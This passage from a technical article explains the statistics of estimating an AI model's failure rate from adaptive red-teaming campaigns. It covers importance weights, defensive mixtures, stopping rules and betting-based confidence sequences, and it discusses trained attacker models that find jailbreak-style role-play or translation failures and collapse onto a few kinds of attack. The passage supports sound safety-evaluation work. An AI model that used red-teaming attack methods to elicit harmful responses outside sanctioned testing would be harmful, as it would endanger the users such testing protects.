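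Later results are less encouraging. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried the levelled estimator on models that write out full answers. Neither of the two uncertainty measures used to guide selection beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about an item and the target is not. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports that active testing did significantly worse than random sampling on multiple-choice questions, unless the questions were first rewritten as statements to classify.

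Liu and colleagues got better results by dropping individual weights. They split the pool into five groups according to how much the surrogate's ten answers to each question disagreed. They chose how many questions to test in each group, sampled uniformly within it, and averaged the group results weighted by group size. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any grouping fixed in advance, and the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error. The method doesn't use earlier verdicts either.

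### Adding predictions to the estimate

The team can also use predictions in the estimate itself. If a model that takes little compute to run predicts a failure probability g(xᵢ) for every prompt in the pool, the team knows the average prediction ḡ exactly and can subtract g(xᵢ) − ḡ from each verdict without changing the pool average. This technique is called a control variate. If the predictions are good, the adjusted verdicts vary much less than the original ones.

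In the three-prompt pool, suppose the predictions are 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. The adjusted verdicts are then 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23, which still average 1/3. Using them with the levelled weights reduces the standard error from 0.195 to 0.053. If the predictions for A and B are swapped, the standard error rises to 0.31 and some estimates are negative, but the expected value is still 1/3. The team also has to record selection probabilities for misses, because a miss no longer scores zero.

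*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the levelled estimator with such a correction, multiplied by an adjustable factor. The estimate is unbiased if the factor is fixed. Estimating the factor from the collected labels introduces a bias that vanishes as the labels accumulate. The method also selects items by how large the adjusted verdict is likely to be, since that now determines the variance.

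Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on images and tables of numerical data, not on language models. For the numerical data, they updated the surrogate after every label, so earlier results guided selection. For the images, they kept the surrogate fixed. With up to 500 labels, the method generally had a lower error than either uniform sampling or the levelled estimator alone. On the images, the levelled estimator alone did worse than uniform sampling, which they attribute to the surrogate predicting the losses poorly.

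### Letting earlier answers guide the next question

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes the method that most resembles a red team learning from its successes. The method uses records of how earlier models answered each question in a benchmark to estimate which abilities each question requires. When a new model is tested, each answer updates the estimate of its abilities, which in turn updates its predicted chance of success on all the other questions. Those predictions determine how likely each question is to be selected in the next round.

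The score for each round is the average prediction over the whole pool plus a weighted correction,

(1/N) · (z − g)/q,

where z is 1 if the model answered the chosen question correctly and 0 otherwise, g is the predicted chance of success and q is the selection probability. The expected correction is the average prediction error over the pool, so the score is unbiased however bad the predictions are.

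This proof holds only if every question remains available, so Wu and colleagues sample with replacement. They also tried removing used questions and rescaling the selection probabilities while keeping the original formula. This hardly improved the estimates and made them biased, and at larger budgets the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy far less than 95% of the time.

They tested the method on about 2,200 models, using the records of 2,200 older ones. On a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, 1,500 adaptively chosen questions gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly chosen ones, a fivefold saving. The intervals had close to the intended coverage at budgets fixed in advance. (A team that wants to stop whenever the answer looks clear needs a confidence sequence, a range that remains valid at every stopping time.)

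Most of that saving depends on the records of past answers. With only 0.1% of them available, the advantage over the best competing method was small and disappeared at the two largest budgets. On a benchmark with no records, where the team used what it had learned from another benchmark, the saving was at most a factor of 1.32. A red team with a new file of user prompts is closer to this second situation.

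Learning from answers may also help less than the design suggests. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) studied a related method that goes through items in a fixed order and decides whether to label each one. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, labelling every item with the same probability gave intervals about as narrow as favouring the uncertain items, and often slightly narrower. Good predictions may therefore help more when used to compute the estimate than when used to choose items.

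### Do the savings extend to rare failures?

These savings are for estimating averages such as overall accuracy, where a few hundred tests include plenty of both successes and failures. When failures are rare, the saving depends on how well the searcher can predict which prompts will fail.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes safety prompts that produced no failure in five responses and ranks them by how likely they are to fail with more responses. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the hidden failures observed in a Qwen model and 18.7% of those in a Gemma model, compared with 10% for a random choice.

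That is useful for finding failures, but it helps surprisingly little with estimating their frequency. Suppose a team uses the ranking to split the pool into the top 10% and the rest, and divides its tests between the two groups in the best possible way. For rare failures, the variance relative to uniform sampling is

[Σ Wₕ · √(pₕ/p)]²,

where Wₕ is a group's share of the pool, pₕ is its failure rate and p is the overall rate. For Qwen this is (0.1 × √2.54 + 0.9 × √0.83)², or about 0.96. The team finds failures two and a half times as fast in the top group, but its best estimate has only 4% less variance. For Gemma the reduction is under 2%. Most of the failures are still in the other 90% of the pool, so the team has to keep sampling there. If 99% of the failures were in 1% of the pool, the same formula would give a 25-fold reduction.

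Real failures can be that concentrated. Kim and colleagues gave models roughly 100,000 variants of each of several arithmetic problems and used earlier failures to decide which variants to sample more often. For one problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved a single number, and the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. For another, the failure rate was 2.59% and failures were spread more evenly, and the method saved almost no runs.

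The 156-fold saving also depended on what counted as a failure. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 responses to each variant, which removes most random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones. With a vote over four responses, the saving for the same model and problem was only 6%. A red team usually counts single responses, so its failures probably include many that no searcher could predict from the prompt.

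The pool's size also limits how rare a failure the team can measure. If p is 10⁻⁵, about nine in ten random pools of 10,000 prompts contain no failing prompt. Every estimator in this section would then correctly give a pool rate near zero, and the team would learn only that p is probably small. For a standard error of a tenth of p, the pool would need ten million prompts, even if the team tests only a small fraction of them. Kim and colleagues calculated that plain sampling would need the same number of model runs.

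## Why can an unbiased estimate miss most of the risk?

An unbiased estimate is right only on average over repeated campaigns, and a red team usually runs just one. If most of that average comes from rare campaigns with very large estimates, the team will almost certainly not run one of those, and the figure it reports will be far too low.

### Two families of failures

Suppose a model fails on every prompt in two families, role-play and translation, and on no other prompts. Role-play prompts have probability 0.001 under D and translation prompts have probability 0.01, so p = 0.011. The attacker has already found the role-play failures and now draws role-play prompts with probability 0.99. It draws translation prompts with probability 0.0001 and harmless prompts the rest of the time.

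Both families have a positive probability, so the support condition holds and the weighted average is unbiased. A role-play find scores 0.001/0.99, or about 0.001. A translation find scores 0.01/0.0001 = 100. Over 100 draws, the campaign can go three ways:

| Translation prompts drawn | Probability | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | about 0.001 |
| One | 0.99% | about 1 |
| Two or more | 0.005% | 2 or more |

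The estimates average 0.011, which is the true risk, but no single campaign produces an estimate close to that. About 99% of campaigns miss ten elevenths of the risk, and nearly all the others give an estimate of roughly 1, which is ninety times too high. A team would have to run about 300 campaigns to have a 95% chance that at least one of them drew a translation prompt.

The error bar is also far too small. In a typical campaign, almost all the scores are identical, so the team estimates a standard error of about 0.00001 and reports 0.00100 ± 0.00001, when the true standard error is 0.1. Someone who knew nothing about the model and drew 100 prompts from D would have a standard error of 0.010 and a 63% chance of finding a translation failure.

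More draws would eventually correct the estimate, because no score can exceed 100. But reducing the standard error to a tenth of p would take about 830,000 draws from this proposal, compared with about 9,000 from D.

### A proposal that drifts away

Even an endless campaign doesn't help if it uses the drifting proposal that Thijssen and Kappen constructed. In their example, D is the standard bell curve, centred at zero. The quantity to estimate is the average of exp(−x²/2), which is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The proposal in round k is a bell curve of the same width centred at k, so it moves one unit further from zero each round.

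A typical draw in round k lands near k and scores about exp(−k²), which is 0.37 in round 1, 0.02 in round 2 and 0.0001 in round 3. But the expected score is 0.71 in every round, because the rare draws that land near zero get huge weights. Draws within 1.4 of zero account for 95% of the expected score, but by round 7 only about one draw in a hundred million lands there. Over an endless campaign, the expected number of draws in that range is about one, and any such draw will almost certainly come in the first three rounds. After that, the sum of the scores hardly grows while the number of rounds keeps rising, so the average goes to zero.

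An attacker could drift like this by refining its prompts into text that ordinary users are less and less likely to write, so a longer campaign would give a worse estimate.

### Why rewarding success leads here

The attacker in the two-family example has a hit rate of 99%. The ideal proposal for estimating p would draw translation prompts ten times as often as role-play prompts and have a hit rate of 100%, but so would an attacker that wrote only role-play prompts. Training an attacker to maximise its successes therefore barely rewards finding the larger family, and does not reward favouring it once found. The attacker settles on whichever family is easier to find, which does not depend on D.

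Using D in the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. Lu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *On Exploration, Exploitation and Learning in Adaptive Importance Sampling*, consider a sampler that divides the space into parts and draws from each in proportion to its estimated contribution so far. Like the greedy rule in Nie and colleagues' simulations, it can permanently stop sampling a part after an unlucky start. Suppose a family of prompts has a probability of 0.1 under D and the model fails on one in ten of them. The family contributes 0.01 to p, but the first try finds no failure nine times out of ten. Its estimated contribution is then zero, and under this rule the attacker never tries it again.

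Lu and colleagues add a bonus for rarely tried parts. The bonus is proportional to √(log t/N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of draws from that part. They prove that the proposal's expected shortfall relative to the best possible split between the parts tends to zero.

The proof requires a list of parts that together cover the whole space, at least one draw from each part, and a known limit on how much scores vary within each part. The guarantee also weakens as the list gets longer, especially if a single unknown part holds most of the probability. A red team could use topics as its parts. But failures outside the listed topics would fall under "everything else", which the team would still need a way to sample.

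Yang and colleagues show how under-coverage, in which a proposal gives some failures far too little probability relative to the others, enters the variance. Their algebra for responses applies equally to prompts. If r is the attacker's hit rate, the variance of a single score, divided by p², is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The first term measures how rare finds are. The χ² in the second measures how much the attacker's distribution of finds over the failing prompts differs from those prompts' relative probabilities under D. In the two-family example, plain sampling from D gives a first term of 90 and a second of zero. The attacker has learned to avoid almost all misses, which reduces the first term to 0.01, but the second rises to about 8,263, making the estimate far less reliable.

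The signal that guides the search can also cause it to miss failures. Yang and colleagues point out that a high signal for some harmless cases only wastes draws, while a low signal for some real failures steers the search away from them. They add a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution. When the penalty was too weak, their proposal distribution collapsed onto cases with a high signal, and the resulting estimate of the failure probability was far too low. A stronger penalty limits this concentration, but it can't recover failures for which the signal is systematically low.

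### Why the draws can't reveal what is missing

A careful team checks its estimate before reporting it, usually by calculating how much the scores vary. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on safety tests for systems such as self-driving cars, proves that this check can fail. In its example, x comes from a standard bell curve, and a failure occurs if x is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The proposal is a bell curve centred at γ, so it covers only the upper region well.

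With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the upper region has a probability of 0.00003 and the lower one, below −3, has a probability of 0.00135. Only about one in a trillion draws from the proposal lands in the lower region, so in practice the estimate settles on 0.00003, more than forty times too low. By the theorem, the true relative error grows exponentially with γ, while the error calculated from the draws very probably grows much more slowly. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same danger, in which the failures found so far all have moderate weights because the sampler hasn't yet reached the most probable ones.

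*The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) gives a more general result about stopping once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. With high probability, this happens by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, and not on D, the proposal or the quantity being estimated. Passing this test is therefore not a reliable sign that a particular estimate has converged.

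Another common check is the effective sample size, which is meant to show how many ordinary draws a weighted sample is worth. The usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. Elvira and Martino warn that a high value doesn't show that the estimate is reliable, although a low value is a sign of a problem. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue that the formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to regard even as a reasonable approximation of what it is meant to measure.

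In the two-family example, effective sample size doesn't distinguish a campaign that misses most of the risk from one that estimates it accurately. A typical campaign has 99 role-play finds with identical weights, so the effective sample size of its finds is 99. A second attacker draws role-play prompts with probability 0.09 and translation prompts with probability 0.90, roughly in proportion to D. Its finds also have almost identical weights, so their effective sample size is also about 99, but its estimate is typically within about 1% of p. Including the harmless draws doesn't help, because in both campaigns a single harmless prompt has a weight of about 100 and reduces the effective sample size to about 1.

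The effective sample size of the finds collapses in the 1% of campaigns that draw a translation prompt. If the team discards those campaigns as unreliable, it loses the only ones that found the larger risk, and the expected estimate from the rest is 0.001.

Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to adjust their penalty during training, but they state that observed weights can't be used to certify that the proposal covers failures nobody has observed. Direct estimates of χ² have the same problem, because the failures that contribute most to χ² are the ones the proposal is least likely to draw. In a typical two-family campaign, the estimate is zero.

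Even testing the method on a model whose failure probability is known may not expose the problem. Yang and colleagues note that the squared relative error of an underestimate cannot exceed 1, however severe the underestimate, while that of a large overestimate can be in the thousands. If a team repeats the two-family campaign 20 times, there is an 82% chance that no campaign draws a translation prompt. The average squared relative error would then be 0.83, slightly better than the 0.90 expected from plain sampling with the same number of draws, even though the attacker's true expected error is 83.

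Some checks examine the proposals instead of the weights. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) introduces an "effective number of proposals", which shows when several proposals have collapsed onto the same region. A team running five attackers could use it to find out whether all five are writing the same kind of prompt. If they are, the team has good reason to try other kinds, but the measure doesn't show which ones to try.

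Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of relying on the draws alone. They train a classifier to outline a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that whole region. The region is guaranteed to contain every failure only if scenarios can be ordered so that when one fails, every more extreme one also fails. This might hold for the speed of an approaching car, but prompts have no comparable ordering.

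### Drawing some prompts from D

The standard protection is a defensive mixture, in which the attacker draws from D with probability λ in every round, so no weight can exceed 1/λ.

Mixing in draws from D changes little for families the attacker already visits often. For a family it would otherwise never visit, these draws provide nearly all the protection. If the family has probability d under D, each round draws it with probability λd. After n rounds, the expected number of finds is λnd, and the family contributes about d/(λn) to the variance. Both values are the same as for λn ordinary draws from D.

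The table applies this to the two-family example with 100 draws.

| λ | Chance of missing the translation family | Standard error | Standard error of 100λ ordinary draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.100 | – |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With λ = 0.1, the largest possible score falls from 100 to about 9, and the standard error falls by a factor of three. But nine in ten campaigns still produce an estimate of about 0.001. If a family has a probability of one in a million, the team could expect to find it once in every ten million draws.

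A defensive mixture serves mainly to limit the variance of the estimate rather than to discover failures. However badly the attacker has learned, the variance can't exceed (p/λ − p²)/n, which is close to that of λn ordinary draws. The drawback is that the attacker can't use a fraction λ of the budget to search where it has learned to expect failures.

Since a large λ wastes draws once the attacker has learned well, it is natural to reduce it over time. Delyon and Portier (2020), in *Safe adaptive importance sampling*, analyse a scheme of this kind. In round k, the sampler uses

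qₖ = (1 − λₖ) · (learned density) + λₖ · (safe density).

The learned density is a smoothed version of the weighted draws so far. The safe density spreads more widely than the target, so the sampler keeps drawing from the whole space. In one illustration, the sampler takes all of the first 500 draws from the safe density, then 10% of the next 500 and 5% of the last 500.

Delyon and Portier prove that if λₖ shrinks to zero slowly enough, the learned density converges to the target everywhere, and the estimate becomes as precise as if the sampler had used the target from the start. λₖ must shrink slowly so that safe draws keep accumulating. With λₖ = 1/k², an endless campaign would include fewer than two safe draws on average, so an undiscovered family could easily stay undiscovered. With λₖ = 1/k^0.4, the first 10,000 rounds would include about 420 on average.

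This is the strongest guarantee available for a sampler that starts without information about the target and becomes efficient, but it is of limited use to a red team. The proof requires a smooth target density, while a model can fail on one prompt and not on another that differs by a single word. The rate at which λₖ may shrink also depends on the number of dimensions. With the best choice of smoothing, it has to shrink more slowly than about k^(−0.44) in one dimension and k^(−0.04) in a hundred, so in a hundred dimensions it would hardly shrink at all during a realistic campaign. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it applies only after enough safe draws to find everything that matters.

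The safe distribution can be something other than D. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses one that reaches far into the tails, which makes it more likely to find the third of three failure regions in a two-dimensional test. A red team could do something similar by spreading a tenth of its draws evenly over a list of 1,000 topics. If all the prompts on one topic fail and that topic has a probability of one in a million under D, the team can expect one find in 10,000 draws, compared with one in ten million if that tenth came from D. But this doesn't help with failures on topics missing from the list, and it samples common topics less often than D does, so it is safer to draw from both D and the list.

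### Attackers rewarded for variety

Diversity would be valuable if it made the attacker sample from the missing family. In the two-family example, an attacker that divided 99% of its draws equally between role-play and translation would have a standard error of 0.0009, less than a hundredth of the original attacker's. It needs a reasonable number of draws from each family, but doesn't have to match the exact proportions under D.

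Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several proposals together and reward them for differing from one another. They also draw 30% to 50% of points from a very broad distribution early in training, and 5% to 15% by the end. In a test with four separate, equally likely failure regions, the typical relative error with two proposals was 0.51, about what an estimate would have if it missed two of the regions. Taking twenty times as many draws at each training step reduced the error only to 0.38. With four proposals, it was between 0.01 and 0.03.

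The experiment shows that a search can need more separate proposals rather than more draws. But it varied the number of proposals and not the reward for making them differ, so it doesn't show how much that reward contributed. Helal and Elvira note that it is easy to choose the number of proposals when the number of failure regions is known, which it never is for a language model.

The evidence from attacks on language models is less encouraging. *Active Attacks* (2025) compares attackers trained in several ways, using a safety classifier to sort their prompts into 11 hazard categories. A basic reinforcement learner collapsed onto a few kinds of attack. Adding a novelty bonus increased variety slightly, as did using a GFlowNet, a model trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. The example prompts from both methods still converged on a single category. The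 paper's own method, which leads the attacker from easy attacks to harder ones, found prompts in 6 of the 11 categories.

These results suggest that different wording is a poor substitute for different kinds of failure. An attacker can earn a novelty bonus by writing a thousand distinct role-play prompts without ever trying a translation prompt. Covering six categories is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show whether the other five contain failures, or whether the attacker has found the most common failures within the six.

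GFlowNets are still interesting for estimation because one trained perfectly on the reward D(x) · f(x) would be the ideal zero-variance proposal. In practice, the attacker can learn only from rewards for prompts that someone has tried, so it still has to discover each family first. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) also report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that these models are prone to instability and collapse during training, and that noisy rewards from red teaming make the collapse worse. Their version compares pairs of prompts, so it doesn't need to estimate a normalising constant, and it masks unreliable rewards. It produced more varied and more successful attacks in their tests, but those results don't measure how much of p the attacks covered.

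A red team can sensibly spend most of its budget on varied attackers and reserve a fixed share for draws from D. The attackers may find a rare family thousands of times sooner than ordinary sampling would, but nobody can say in advance how likely they are to find one that isn't on any list. For ordinary sampling, the chance that m draws from D all miss a family of probability d is (1 − d)ᵐ, whether or not the family is on a list.

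## What confidence can be stated, and when may the search stop?

A red team rarely keeps to a number of rounds fixed in advance. It may stop at the first serious failure, or once the estimate seems to have settled. Even a fixed dollar budget can make a campaign's length depend on its results, if harmful responses run longer than refusals. The proofs of unbiasedness so far assume a fixed number of rounds, as does the usual error bar.

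### Stopping because of a result

Suppose the toy attacker stops when it finds a failure, or after two rounds if it finds none. It always draws uniformly, so a failure scores 0.03.

| Campaign | Probability | Rounds | Sum of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit | 0.333 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| miss, hit | 0.222 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| miss, miss | 0.444 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 1.667 | 0.0167 | 0.0133 |

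The weighted average now has an expected value of 0.0133, a third higher than the true value of 0.01, because an early hit ends the campaign before any miss can lower the average.

The opposite rule biases the estimate downwards. If the attacker stops after a miss in round 1 but continues with the C-heavy proposal after a hit, the expected average is 0.0067. Even with the same attacker and correct weights, a team can bias its estimate up or down by choosing when to stop.

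The sum of the scores doesn't have this problem. Wald's identity states that

expected sum of scores = p × expected number of rounds.

In the table, 0.0167 = 0.01 × 1.667. The proof resembles the one for a fixed number of rounds:

1. The team decides whether to run round t using only the results of earlier rounds.
2. If round t takes place, its expected score is p, whatever those results were. If it doesn't, it adds nothing. So on average round t adds p times the probability that it takes place.
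3. Adding these probabilities over all rounds gives the expected number of rounds.

Dividing the sum by the *expected* number of rounds would therefore give an unbiased estimate. The average is biased because it divides by the actual number, which tends to be small when the scores are high. A team can't know the expected number from a single campaign, but if it runs many, it can divide the total score by the total number of rounds. That ratio converges to p whatever stopping rule the campaigns share.

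Stopping because of a result also invalidates ordinary error bars and significance tests. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies that compared two identical groups and checked the data 100 times. Stopping at the first result that passed an ordinary 5% significance test produced false positives in 37.6% of the studies. A betting-type test, described below and built for continuous monitoring, produced them in 2.2%.

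### When the variance never settles

An error bar can mislead even if the campaign's length was fixed. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution. For an adaptive search, the justification is the martingale central limit theorem. It has two main conditions:

- No single round accounts for more than a negligible share of the total variance.
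- The variances of the rounds, each calculated given the history, add up to nearly the same total in every campaign.

Delyon and Portier satisfied the second condition by assuming that the variance under the attacker's proposals converges to a single value, V*. The variance may never converge to V* if early luck determines which proposals the attacker uses later. Suppose the toy attacker uses the C-heavy proposal for the rest of the campaign if round 1 is a hit, and the uniform one if it is a miss. After 100 rounds, the standard error is about 0.0003 in a third of campaigns and 0.0014 in the others. The estimates from all campaigns then form a narrow bell curve on top of a wide one, which a single standard error can't describe.

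The simplest remedy is to calculate the standard error from the campaign's own scores. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (Saco, 2026) simulated an experiment in which an opening phase determines whether 80% or 20% of later subjects receive a treatment. Intervals based on one average variance contained the true effect 89% of the time in the noisier case and at least 99% of the time in the other. Intervals based on each run's own scores contained it 94% to 97% of the time in both cases.

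Saco states a theorem that extends this result to almost any adaptive rule, provided that the probabilities are logged and stay away from zero and one. The theorem looks too broad. Saco's simulation left the opening phase out of the estimate, but if the first half of the data both counts towards the estimate and sets the later variance, the same chance variation affects the estimate and its error bar. The estimate's error, measured in standard errors, would then average about 0.08 instead of zero, however long the experiment ran. A two-sided interval would still have 95% coverage, because fewer misses on one side would offset the extra misses on the other. A one-sided upper bound, which is often what a safety team wants, would have slightly inaccurate coverage.

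Poor records do far more damage. In another of Saco's simulations, the analysis assumed a probability of 0.5 throughout instead of using the logged values. With 1,000 subjects, the 95% interval contained the true value in only 0.5% of runs. Fitting predictions to the same results they later adjust can also reduce coverage. In an experiment with 250 subjects, coverage fell to 82%, compared with 95% when the predictions used only earlier data.

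### Remedies from bandit experiments

Much of the work on this problem comes from experiments run by multi-armed bandit algorithms, whose options are called arms. In red teaming, each arm could be an attack family, and the arm's average result would be that family's success rate.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) begins with an experiment on two equally good arms. The algorithm picks each arm with probability 0.5 for the first half, then picks whichever looks better with probability 0.9. Dividing each result by the probability of choosing its arm removes the bias from the arm's average. But in the second half, these weighted results have nine times as much variance if the arm's probability fell to 0.1 as they do if it rose to 0.9, so the estimates follow a heavy-tailed mixture distribution.

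Their remedy gives the rounds unequal weights. If eₜ is the arm's probability in round t, the variance of that round's score is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ. Multiplying the score by √eₜ makes every round contribute the same variance, so the total variance no longer depends on what happened in the experiment. The estimate is then divided by the sum of these weights. Because that sum is random, it introduces a small bias that disappears as the experiment grows. The arm's probability also must not shrink too fast. A floor proportional to 1/t^0.7 is high enough, but one proportional to 1/t is not.

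Hadad and colleagues tested this on three arms over up to 100,000 rounds. The unweighted estimate was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. Intervals from plain averages contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were similar. Intervals from the reweighted estimates contained it roughly as often as they should, even for an arm that the algorithm had tried only about 50 times. A second version, which reduces the weight of improbable rounds more sharply, gave narrower intervals for that arm.

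Another approach is to standardise each batch separately. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that the ordinary difference between two arms' averages doesn't become normal when the arms are equally good, because common algorithms then never settle on how often to use each. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the two arms within each batch.
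2. Divide it by that batch's own standard error.
3. Add up the results and divide by the square root of the number of batches.

The algorithm's probabilities are fixed within a batch, so each standardised difference is approximately normal whatever happened in earlier batches. In simulations with 25 draws per batch, the batch method controlled false positives more reliably than Hadad and colleagues' weights up to a total of about 300 draws. From about 500 draws, both methods had the right error rate, and the weights were slightly better at detecting a real difference. The batch method also worked when both arms' averages drifted together, as they might if a judge became stricter halfway through a campaign.

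These methods compare families well, but they are harder to apply to p. A later paper, *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021), uses the square root of the importance weight. Squaring this in the variance gives the ordinary importance weight, so the proposal cancels out of the variance, but it no longer cancels out of the mean. In the toy example, a round scored this way would average 0.058 under the uniform proposal and 0.095 under the C-heavy one. The method suits a quantity that is the same whichever proposal the attacker uses, such as one family's success rate. The overall failure probability depends on the mix of prompts, so it needs the full weight.

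An evaluator could keep the full weights and reweight the rounds by their estimated variance. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) does something similar for experiments where the best arm varies from case to case, estimating each round's variance from the data. As noted earlier, a batch that turns up no failures has an estimated variance of zero, which is a problem for both this method and standardising by batch when failures are rare.

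Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, instead study when the variance stabilizes without reweighting. They prove a central limit theorem that applies if the probabilities converge, or if they depend only on limited recent history and don't vary too much. An attacker model whose context window holds only its latest attempts is closer to the second case than one that trains on every verdict.

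These intervals are approximations that become more accurate as the campaign finds more failures, and they are valid only if the campaign's length was chosen in advance. They don't account for a whole family of failures that the campaign misses, as nearly all campaigns did in the two-family example. A campaign that found no failures would report 0 ± 0.

### Betting against a failure rate

A confidence sequence gives a range after every round, and with 95% probability *all* the ranges contain p. The team can therefore stop after any round, for any reason, and report the current range.

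Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build these ranges from imaginary bets. For each candidate value m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that p = m. Before round t, the gambler chooses a stake λₜ using only the history. After the round, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λₜ · (Yₜ − m),

where Yₜ is the round's weighted score. A positive stake makes money when the score is above m, and a negative one when it is below. The stake must be small enough that wealth can never become negative.

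If p really is m, this factor has an expected value of 1 given any history, so the gambler's wealth is a martingale. Ville's inequality limits how large it can get. A martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most α of *ever* reaching 1/α. For α = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. The reasoning is short:

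1. Let the gambler quit on reaching 20.
2. No quitting rule makes a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1.
3. If the gambler reached 20 more than one time in twenty, the expected final wealth would be more than 1.

The confidence sequence consists of every m for which the gambler betting against m has not yet reached a wealth of 20. It wrongly excludes p only if the gambler betting against p reaches 20, which happens with probability at most 5%. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim being bet against is true.

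The method needs scores with a known upper limit and the same expected value given any history, which correct weighting ensures. The rounds don't have to be independent, and the variance doesn't have to settle. According to *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), the stake is the only free choice in the construction. A badly chosen stake widens the range but never makes it invalid.

In the toy example, an attacker using the C-heavy proposal scores 0.0111 for a hit. Suppose a gambler bets against m = 0.005 with a stake of 163.6. Each hit doubles the gambler's wealth, and each miss reduces it to 18% of its previous value. Five hits in a row, which happen 59% of the time, multiply it by 32. The team can then stop and state with 95% confidence that p is above 0.005, because the same stake would have earned more against any lower value.

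Confidence sequences are usually wider than intervals designed for a search of fixed length. Hadad and colleagues included an older kind of confidence sequence in their simulations and found it conservative and often wide. But their own intervals, which use a normal approximation, relied on dozens of observations even for the least-used arm, and a red team looking for rare failures may have none.

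### A campaign without failures

Five rounds were enough to show that p is above 0.005, but showing that p is below some value takes far longer. Suppose the attacker draws from D a tenth of the time (a defensive mixture), which caps the weights at 10, and never finds a failure.

To exclude m = 0.001, the gambler bets that scores will be lower than m. The largest allowable stake is 1/(10 − m) in that direction, because a find with a weight of 10 would then take all the gambler's money. With this stake, each miss multiplies the gambler's wealth by

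10/(10 − 0.001) ≈ 1.0001.

At that rate, the wealth takes 29,956 rounds to reach 20. If every prompt came from D, no weight would exceed 1, each miss would multiply the wealth by 1/(1 − 0.001), and 2,995 rounds would be enough. The usual fixed-sample calculation gives the same number, since 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05, so being allowed to stop at any time requires no extra rounds in this case.

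| Share of draws from D | Largest weight | Rounds without a failure needed to exclude p ≥ 0.001 | Expected draws from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29,956 | 2,996 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5,990 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the prompts from the attacker's learned proposal add nothing to the evidence of absence. Only draws from D can find failures that the learned proposal never generates, so this isn't a weakness of the betting method. If such failures made up a thousandth of D, 5% of campaigns would complete 29,956 rounds without finding one. Excluding a failure rate of 0.001 sooner requires an assumption about where the failures are. An adaptive search can quickly show that a model fails at more than a given rate, but used this way it offers no advantage for certifying that failures are absent.

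Betting the maximum is also risky, because a single find with a weight of 10 leaves the gambler with nothing for the rest of the campaign. With half the stake, the same find would only halve the gambler's wealth, but a clean campaign would need about 59,900 rounds. Finds with small weights do little harm. In the bet against m = 0.001, a find with a weight of 0.001 leaves the gambler's wealth unchanged, so a team can keep finding very improbable failures and still accumulate evidence that the total rate is low.

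The choice of confidence sequence matters enormously for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples responses to one prompt and stops once a range around the observed failure rate lies entirely on one side of a permitted rate. After n responses, the range extends

√(ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n))

in each direction, where δ is the allowed error probability. This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which takes no account of how little the results vary when failures are rare. With δ = 0.05, certifying a rate below 0.001 would take about 3.4 million responses without a failure. Betting on the same independent responses would take 2,995.

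### Stopping early on a fixed pool

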